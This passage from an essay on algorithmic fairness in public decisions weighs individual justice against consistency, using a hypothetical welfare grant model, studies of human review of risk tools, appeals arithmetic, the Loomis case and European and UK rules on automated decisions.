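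On the conduct reading, judging people as individuals means judging them by their own choices. An auditor could separate features that record what people did, such as missing a court date, from features like age, and calculate how much each kind contributes to the score. The Lipschitz condition doesn't make this distinction, and a similarity metric may give a ten-year age difference as much weight as a conviction. Even a model that used only conduct would hold a person responsible for how earlier people performed, as Cen and Raghavan say of a system that predicts students' grades.

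In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues that when judges rely on predictions of reoffending, a defendant's reasons for not reoffending matter less than the statistical traits they share with past reoffenders. The court can then form its view of defendants without hearing from them. Geddes doesn't propose banning these predictions, and warns against nostalgia for an idea of the self-determining individual that ignores social conditions. An auditor could count how many defendants had a chance to explain themselves, but couldn't measure whether their explanations changed how the judge saw them.

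Eidelson's agency condition is even harder to measure. Two officials might detain the same people, one because she thinks they can't help offending and the other because he expects them to choose to offend. Only the first disparages their capacity to choose, but the records of the officials' decisions would be identical. Binns's "only superficially" is therefore right on the conduct reading.

Jorgensen's reading, which concerns the fair distribution of burdens, is the easiest to audit. An auditor can check whether the authority has published its predictors, whether people understand them, and how many people could realistically change each one. She can also compare the extra burdens a predictor places on people with the benefits those people receive. Individual fairness tests none of this, since a program that secretly scored people by their neighbourhood could still satisfy the Lipschitz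 condition. "Only superficially" is therefore true of individual fairness, but not of every possible measure.

Some officials would object that publishing the predictors lets people manipulate them. Jorgensen answers that this is a problem only if a predictor is weakly connected to what it is meant to predict and people can easily change it without changing whether they qualify. Law schools can openly use an entrance test because practising for it also improves the reasoning that students will need. The office's model is more open to manipulation, because Ana could raise her score from 0.42 to 0.51 by leaving one more bill unpaid, which is easy and wouldn't make her any poorer.

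On the equity reading, the office can count how many applicants ask for an exception to the usual rule and how many get one. But making an exception can worsen the office's individual fairness result. Under the lottery, which satisfied the Lipschitz condition, Ana and Ben each have a 0.42 chance. If a caseworker hears Ben's story and pays him, his chance becomes 1 while Ana's stays at 0.42. They are at distance 0 on the form, so the system now fails the condition. An auditor who knew only the form would report the exception as unfair, so individual fairness measured in this way conflicts with equity.

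On the all-information reading, the office could test new questions on a sample of applicants and record what each question costs and how many decisions it changes. Cen and Raghavan would also have the office consider the remaining uncertainty and the harm of a wrong decision. They imagine a program that uses every fact available at a baby's birth to predict whether the child will commit murder. The prediction would be as individual as possible, but far too uncertain to justify locking the child up for life. Refusing a grant does much less harm, so the office needs less certainty, but it should require more for applicants who may lose their homes than for others.

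Individual fairness can come closer to this reading than Binns allows. Farid has four overdue bills and scores 0.60. Suppose he lost his income when his employer went bankrupt, and an expert who has interviewed him and Ben judges them only 0.02 apart in hardship. Their chances in the lottery differ by 0.18, so the lottery fails the Lipschitz condition because of a fact that the form left out. Dwork and colleagues' definition allows this, since it doesn't require the distances to come from the model's own features. Binns's first step is therefore true of the model but not necessarily of the similarity metric.

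The test still depends on Farid's score. If it had also been 0.42, the lottery would have treated both men equally badly, and comparing them would have revealed nothing. The test also depends on an expert having heard Ben's story. "Only superficially" is accurate if an auditor calculates the distances from the form, but too strong if they come from people who know the applicants' full circumstances.

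## Can human review secure individual justice without losing consistency?

Every measurement that distinguished Ben from Ana depended on someone first speaking to Ben. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, goes further, arguing that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. He again takes individual justice to rule out generalising from earlier cases, and he distinguishes it from consistency and from fairness as non-discrimination.

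The separation is useful because an office may keep people involved for different reasons. Suppose four caseworkers check the model's refusals. One finds that a clerk typed the wrong number of overdue bills. Another notices that the office wrongly refuses rural applicants more often than city applicants. A third compares Ana's form with Cora's. The fourth phones Ben and asks whether the office should know anything else. An office that employed only the first three could truthfully say that it uses human review, but it would still refuse Ben.

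Human caseworkers can't meet Binns's definition either, because they generalise too. Language models can now read a letter attached to the form, so the case for human review can't rest on older models being limited to fixed inputs. A more modest case remains, because somebody has to ask Ben about his circumstances, decide whether the answer matters, and have the authority to set the usual rule aside, and a caseworker can do all three. Software that interviewed applicants might manage it too, so the weakest part of Binns's claim is that only humans can provide individual justice.

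### The case against a right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq finds the story troubling but rejects the general right it seems to support.

He argues that people shape a machine's decisions before the machine runs, by choosing its features and training data. He thinks the real dispute is about when people should be involved, not whether. He also doubts that citizens can demand a reasoned decision every time, since officials often give no reasons. A trial judge may reject an objection without explanation, and the US Supreme Court may decline to hear a case without saying why.

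Huq argues that the demand for individual treatment unrealistically assumes that the human uses evidence about the person while the machine uses only statistics. An office can give a machine evidence about the individual, and a caseworker can rely on statistics. He sees no obvious objection to basing predictions on evidence about populations, because governments already rely on such evidence when they require seat belts or vaccinations.

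The comparison with seat belts doesn't help the welfare office much. A seat-belt law puts the same small burden on everyone, whereas the office uses its model to give one person money and refuse another. Ben's hardship also already exists, and the office could find out about it by asking him.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If "well-calibrated" means only what the calibration metric measures, Ben's score of 0.42 already meets the standard, because 42% of the people whose forms match his are in serious hardship. To help him, the right would also have to cover the choice of questions on the form.

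### What people do with an algorithm's advice

Many governments have chosen human oversight anyway. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining the term.

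After comparing these policies with research on how people use algorithms, Green concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies expect. Some people defer to algorithms too readily. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Others override good advice. American judges frequently detain people whom a risk tool recommends releasing, and they often treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm works doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more. Green mentions one exception, a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of their algorithm's errors.

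Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence from criminal justice and found no sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. In some cases the researchers gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate the risk of releasing someone before trial, and in others they withheld it. Judges followed the assessment's recommendations about 70% of the time when they had it, but error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without it.

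The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. A judge who ignores an algorithm isn't relying on it too much, but may still be wrong to ignore it. Neither review offers much evidence about Ben's case, though, because participants in the laboratory experiments normally see only tidy information that is relevant to the prediction. Someone with no information beyond what the model uses has little chance of spotting an exception.

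A study by Angelova and colleagues (2025), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, comes closer to his situation. It looked at 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants, and found that some did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm hadn't used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which didn't predict misconduct particularly well. With only 62 judges the result is tentative, but it suggests that extra information helps some reviewers and misleads others, so the office can't assume that it will help Ben's caseworker.

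### How much people differ on like cases

Two reviewers who learn the right facts may still decide the same case differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report extreme variation between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random. Random assignment rules out the explanation that some judges get weaker cases.

Some disagreement between judges reflects values. A bail judge who detains more people will prevent some crimes but also lock up more people who would have committed none, and judges may reasonably weigh those errors differently. But Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that the additional people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. If judges differed only in how they weighed the errors, a strict judge would detain everyone whom a lenient judge detains, plus the people next in order of risk. Judges also released defendants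 with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%.

The same researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did, apparently because it applied their habits consistently.

People may also consider less of a case than they think. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a simple rule that used only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. The welfare office's crude model also uses two factors, so a person who reviews Ben's case may not consider more of it than the model does.

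### When only some people appeal

Suppose the office refuses 1,000 people in a year, and 50 of them have a hardship like Ben's, which the form doesn't record. Ten of the 50 appeal. Reviewers listen to them and pay eight. The other 42 stay refused, because two lost their appeals and 40 never appealed.

Before the appeals, the office treated all 50 people alike, but badly. It has since corrected eight cases, but people in similar positions now get different results. One way to measure this inconsistency is to count the pairs in which one person got the grant and the other didn't. With eight people paid and 42 refused, there are 8 × 42 = 336 such pairs.

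| What happens | Paid | Refused | Pairs treated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can appeal | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ten appeal and eight win | 8 | 42 | 336 |
| All 50 appeal and 40 win | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| The office pays all 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that reviewers still recognise eight hardships in every ten. Thirty-two more people get the money they need, but the number of mismatched pairs goes up. The best way to minimise that number would be to abolish appeals, so the number is a poor guide to whether a reform has made things better.

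The 42 have a stronger complaint than Eli because they want the office to repeat a correct decision, whereas he wanted it to repeat a mistake it had made for Dev. Paying all 50 would satisfy both individual justice and consistency. Most of the problem in this example comes from giving a hearing only to people who ask for one.

Asking is harder for some people than for others. Green objects that a right to human review after a decision leaves the work to people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom have neither the means nor the knowledge to use it. A man nursing a dying parent may not have an afternoon to spare for an appeal form. This is one of the two challenges that Binns raises, that uneven use of human judgement can distribute individual justice unequally. (The other is how to fit it alongside consistency and non-discrimination when people and algorithms share the work.)

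The principles do conflict in the case of the two people who appealed and lost. Reviewers heard their stories and reached a different conclusion about them than about the other eight. The office could reduce such differences with a guideline, such as paying anyone who has lost more than half of their income. But the more closely reviewers follow the guideline, the less they can do for somebody whose hardship takes another form.

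### Can the rule learn from successful appeals?

The obvious repair is to feed the appeals back into the model. Whether it works depends on what the office changes.

Suppose the office retrains its model but keeps the same form. Of 200 past applicants with two overdue bills and 30% of income spent on rent, 84 were in serious hardship, which gives the score of 0.42. If all eight successful appellants gave the same answers as Ben, adding them raises the score to 0.44 (92 out of 208), and the office still refuses everyone with those answers. After 32 such appeals, the score would be exactly 0.50 (116 out of 232), and the office would then pay everyone with those answers, including people on a full wage, because the model gives identical answers the same score.

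Adding a question works better. If next year's form asks whether the applicant has recently lost their main income, most people like Ben will get the grant without appealing. Cen and Raghavan describe this as a benefit of letting people contest decisions, because successful challenges show developers where a rule needs improving. But the new rule is also a generalisation, so it may pay someone who lost a job but has large savings, and it will miss someone who kept their job but has to pay for a funeral.

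That is a reason to keep hearing appeals after the office has changed the form, but not to reject the new rule, which would do better than the old one. The office learned from people who didn't fit the old form which question was missing, and it will have to learn about the next one the same way.

A better form also doesn't help the 42 people whom the office has already refused. The 1,000 files don't contain the relevant fact, so the office can't tell which people these are and would have to contact everyone. If it doesn't, the mistake may continue. Cen and Raghavan warn of a feedback loop in which welfare agencies train later models on the people they chose to help, and those models go on refusing the people whom earlier models wrongly refused.

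### Two requirements of the rule of law

Chiao thinks it is difficult to settle the conflict by ranking one principle above the other, because both belong to the rule of law. The argument for individualised decisions is that a court must check whether the government may lawfully use its power in this particular case. A court that relies on what is generally true allows the government to act against Jones because it could lawfully act against many people like him. But the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they can't do without generalising.

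Sentencing hearings combine attention to the individual with comparison to other cases. Each side's lawyer presents earlier cases that favour their client and explains why the other side's cases are different. The judge attends to the defendant by deciding which other defendants are similar. Chiao concludes that a decision isn't objectionable just because it relies on other cases, and that institutions other than courts may be able to protect people from arbitrary power. For example, a sufficiently reliable speed camera might do so without a hearing in each case.

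This argument fits a speeding fine well because one measurement captures nearly everything relevant. It doesn't fit the hardship grant well, but the office could model its appeals on the sentencing hearing. A reviewer who pays Ben could record the reason, for example that he gave up the household's only wage to care for a relative. Other reviewers could then apply the same reason or explain why a new case is different. This would make the office's decisions more consistent among people who get a hearing, but it wouldn't help those who never ask for one.

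### Do people find human decisions fairer?

Green reports that people tend to regard algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and that some find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. One of the studies behind this, *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018), describes three experiments with different scenarios and different ways of explaining an algorithm's decision. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, roughly the complaints that Ana and Ben make. The style of explanation mattered mainly when one person could compare several styles. An office that explains all its refusals in the same style may therefore gain little by choosing a better one.

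People's preferences aren't a reliable guide to which decisions are better. Huq recounts how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective program in 2018 for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower hit rate. Not everyone prefers human contact, either. Chiao quotes Huq's suggestion that some people might find it more dignified to claim a benefit without having to explain themselves to an official.

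There is still a reason to hear people even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) cites a British parole decision for the idea that people see themselves as responsible agents and should be able to take part in decisions about them. But if a caseworker listens sympathetically to Ben and then approves whatever the model recommends, Ben only appears to take part.

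### How the law handles the conflict

English public law protects both consistency and individual justice. Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, refers to the established principle that officials should treat people uniformly unless there is a valid reason not to. Another long-standing rule forbids an authority to "fetter its discretion", which means following a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider exceptions.

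The leading case on fettering concerns grants. In the 1960s, the British government helped firms to buy equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing towards any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, lost its case in 1970. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many applications may adopt a policy as precise as a rule, provided it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

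This rule fits Ben's case well because he has something new to say. The welfare office may use its cut-off for ordinary cases, but someone must be willing to consider his story. The rule entitles him to a hearing, but not necessarily to the money. It also protects only people who speak up, and it doesn't apply if Parliament has set the cut-off itself and left the office no discretion.

Courts can sometimes intervene even then. In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), which Sales discusses, the regulations for a British welfare benefit counted the wages a claimant received in each monthly period. Suppose someone's period began on the 30th, which was also payday. If the next 30th fell on a Sunday, the employer might pay on the Friday. Two months' wages would then count in one period and none in the next, and the claimant's benefit for the first period would fall sharply.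 The government argued that a simple calculation was important for automating millions of awards, but the Court of Appeal held that the system was irrational. Everybody in this position had the same predictable problem, so a better rule would serve them more reliably than thousands of separate appeals.

### *Loomis* and the score that must not decide

Eric Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score meant sentencing him on data about groups rather than as an individual. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing a score must also include warnings about its weaknesses, including that the company keeps secret how it weights the factors in the score and that nobody had yet checked the tool's accuracy on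 people in Wisconsin.

Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action* (2019), points out that *State v. Eric L. Loomis* requires judges to explain which factors other than the COMPAS risk score independently support the sentence. He reads the decision as a compromise in which statistics inform a judge's moral judgement but don't replace it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to clarify that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

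Green finds the compromise contradictory. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the sentence depends on the score after all. A defender could answer that a score might prompt a judge to look more carefully and find independent reasons. That is possible, but a judge who looked more carefully only at people with high scores would treat defendants inconsistently in another way.

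Cen and Raghavan criticise a different part of the ruling, in which the court thought it important that Loomis could check the answers behind his score, such as how often the police had arrested him. They argue that this puts an enormous burden on the defendant, and that a tool's accuracy on average doesn't show that it suits him. Ben's situation shows another limit of checking the answers, because he could find every entry on his form correct.

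### Automated decisions in European and British law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A superficial check by an official could seem to take a decision outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice has made the article harder to avoid by reading it broadly. In 2023 it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score.

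UK law has since moved away from this model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to human intervention. According to Sales, the general prohibition now covers only decisions that use special kinds of personal data, such as medical records.

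If the welfare office's model uses only bills and rent, it can operate under the more permissive rules. If the office adds a question about caring for a dying parent, the answer will probably count as health data, and the stricter rules will apply. The office would then find it harder to automate the decision because it had learned more about the applicant.

The value of human review also depends greatly on how much work the reviewer has to do. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* (2025) advises organisations to watch for further legislation that defines "meaningful" human involvement. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026.

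In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on high-risk systems, including those that govern access to public benefits. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

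Under either regime, a right to human intervention after a decision has the same problem as the appeals example. The office could inform all 1,000 people of their rights, as the law requires, and still hear from only ten of the 50 who most needed to reply.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a right that applies before a decision is made. A decision-maker would have to take appropriate care to rule out that a person is an exception to a data-driven rule before applying it in a way that harms them. More serious harms would require more care, and a quick look would be enough for a trivial decision.

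American law on the death penalty is a comparable case. Some states had made the penalty automatic for certain crimes, partly for the sake of consistency. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record before imposing a death sentence. The automatic rule hadn't made outcomes consistent, because many juries refused to convict people who would then be executed. More generally, taking discretion away from one official can move it to another, as when fixed sentences gave power to prosecutors, who could choose the charge with little scrutiny.

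An applicant would not have to prove that the decision was wrong. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that decides criminal sentences by coin toss. It would be correct about some people by luck, but it would violate the right of everyone it applied to. An office that took proper care could make a mistake without violating anyone's right. People also couldn't escape a rule just by claiming to be exceptions.

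To show how a challenge might work, they borrow a three-stage procedure from American employment law. In Ben's case, it might go like this:

1. Ben shows that the office refused him without adequately considering whether its rule suited him.
2. The office may reply that doing more would have taken too many resources or harmed other people disproportionately.
3. Ben can still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those costs, such as one extra question on the form.

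This moves much of the work from the applicant to the office. The office could, for example, phone all 1,000 people before confirming their refusals. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 167 hours, or between four and five weeks of one caseworker's time. That seems reasonable if somebody might lose their home because of a refusal, but it would be too much for a £10 voucher.

The calls would find most of the 40 people who never appealed, but caseworkers might still disagree about what they heard. Cen and Raghavan leave open exactly how to measure harm, so two offices could take the right seriously and still set different standards of care. If caseworkers recognised eight in every ten hardships, the office would pay 40 of the 50 people and refuse the other ten. Those ten would at least have had a hearing, and they could ask why the office accepted the same reasons in 40 similar cases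 but not in theirs.
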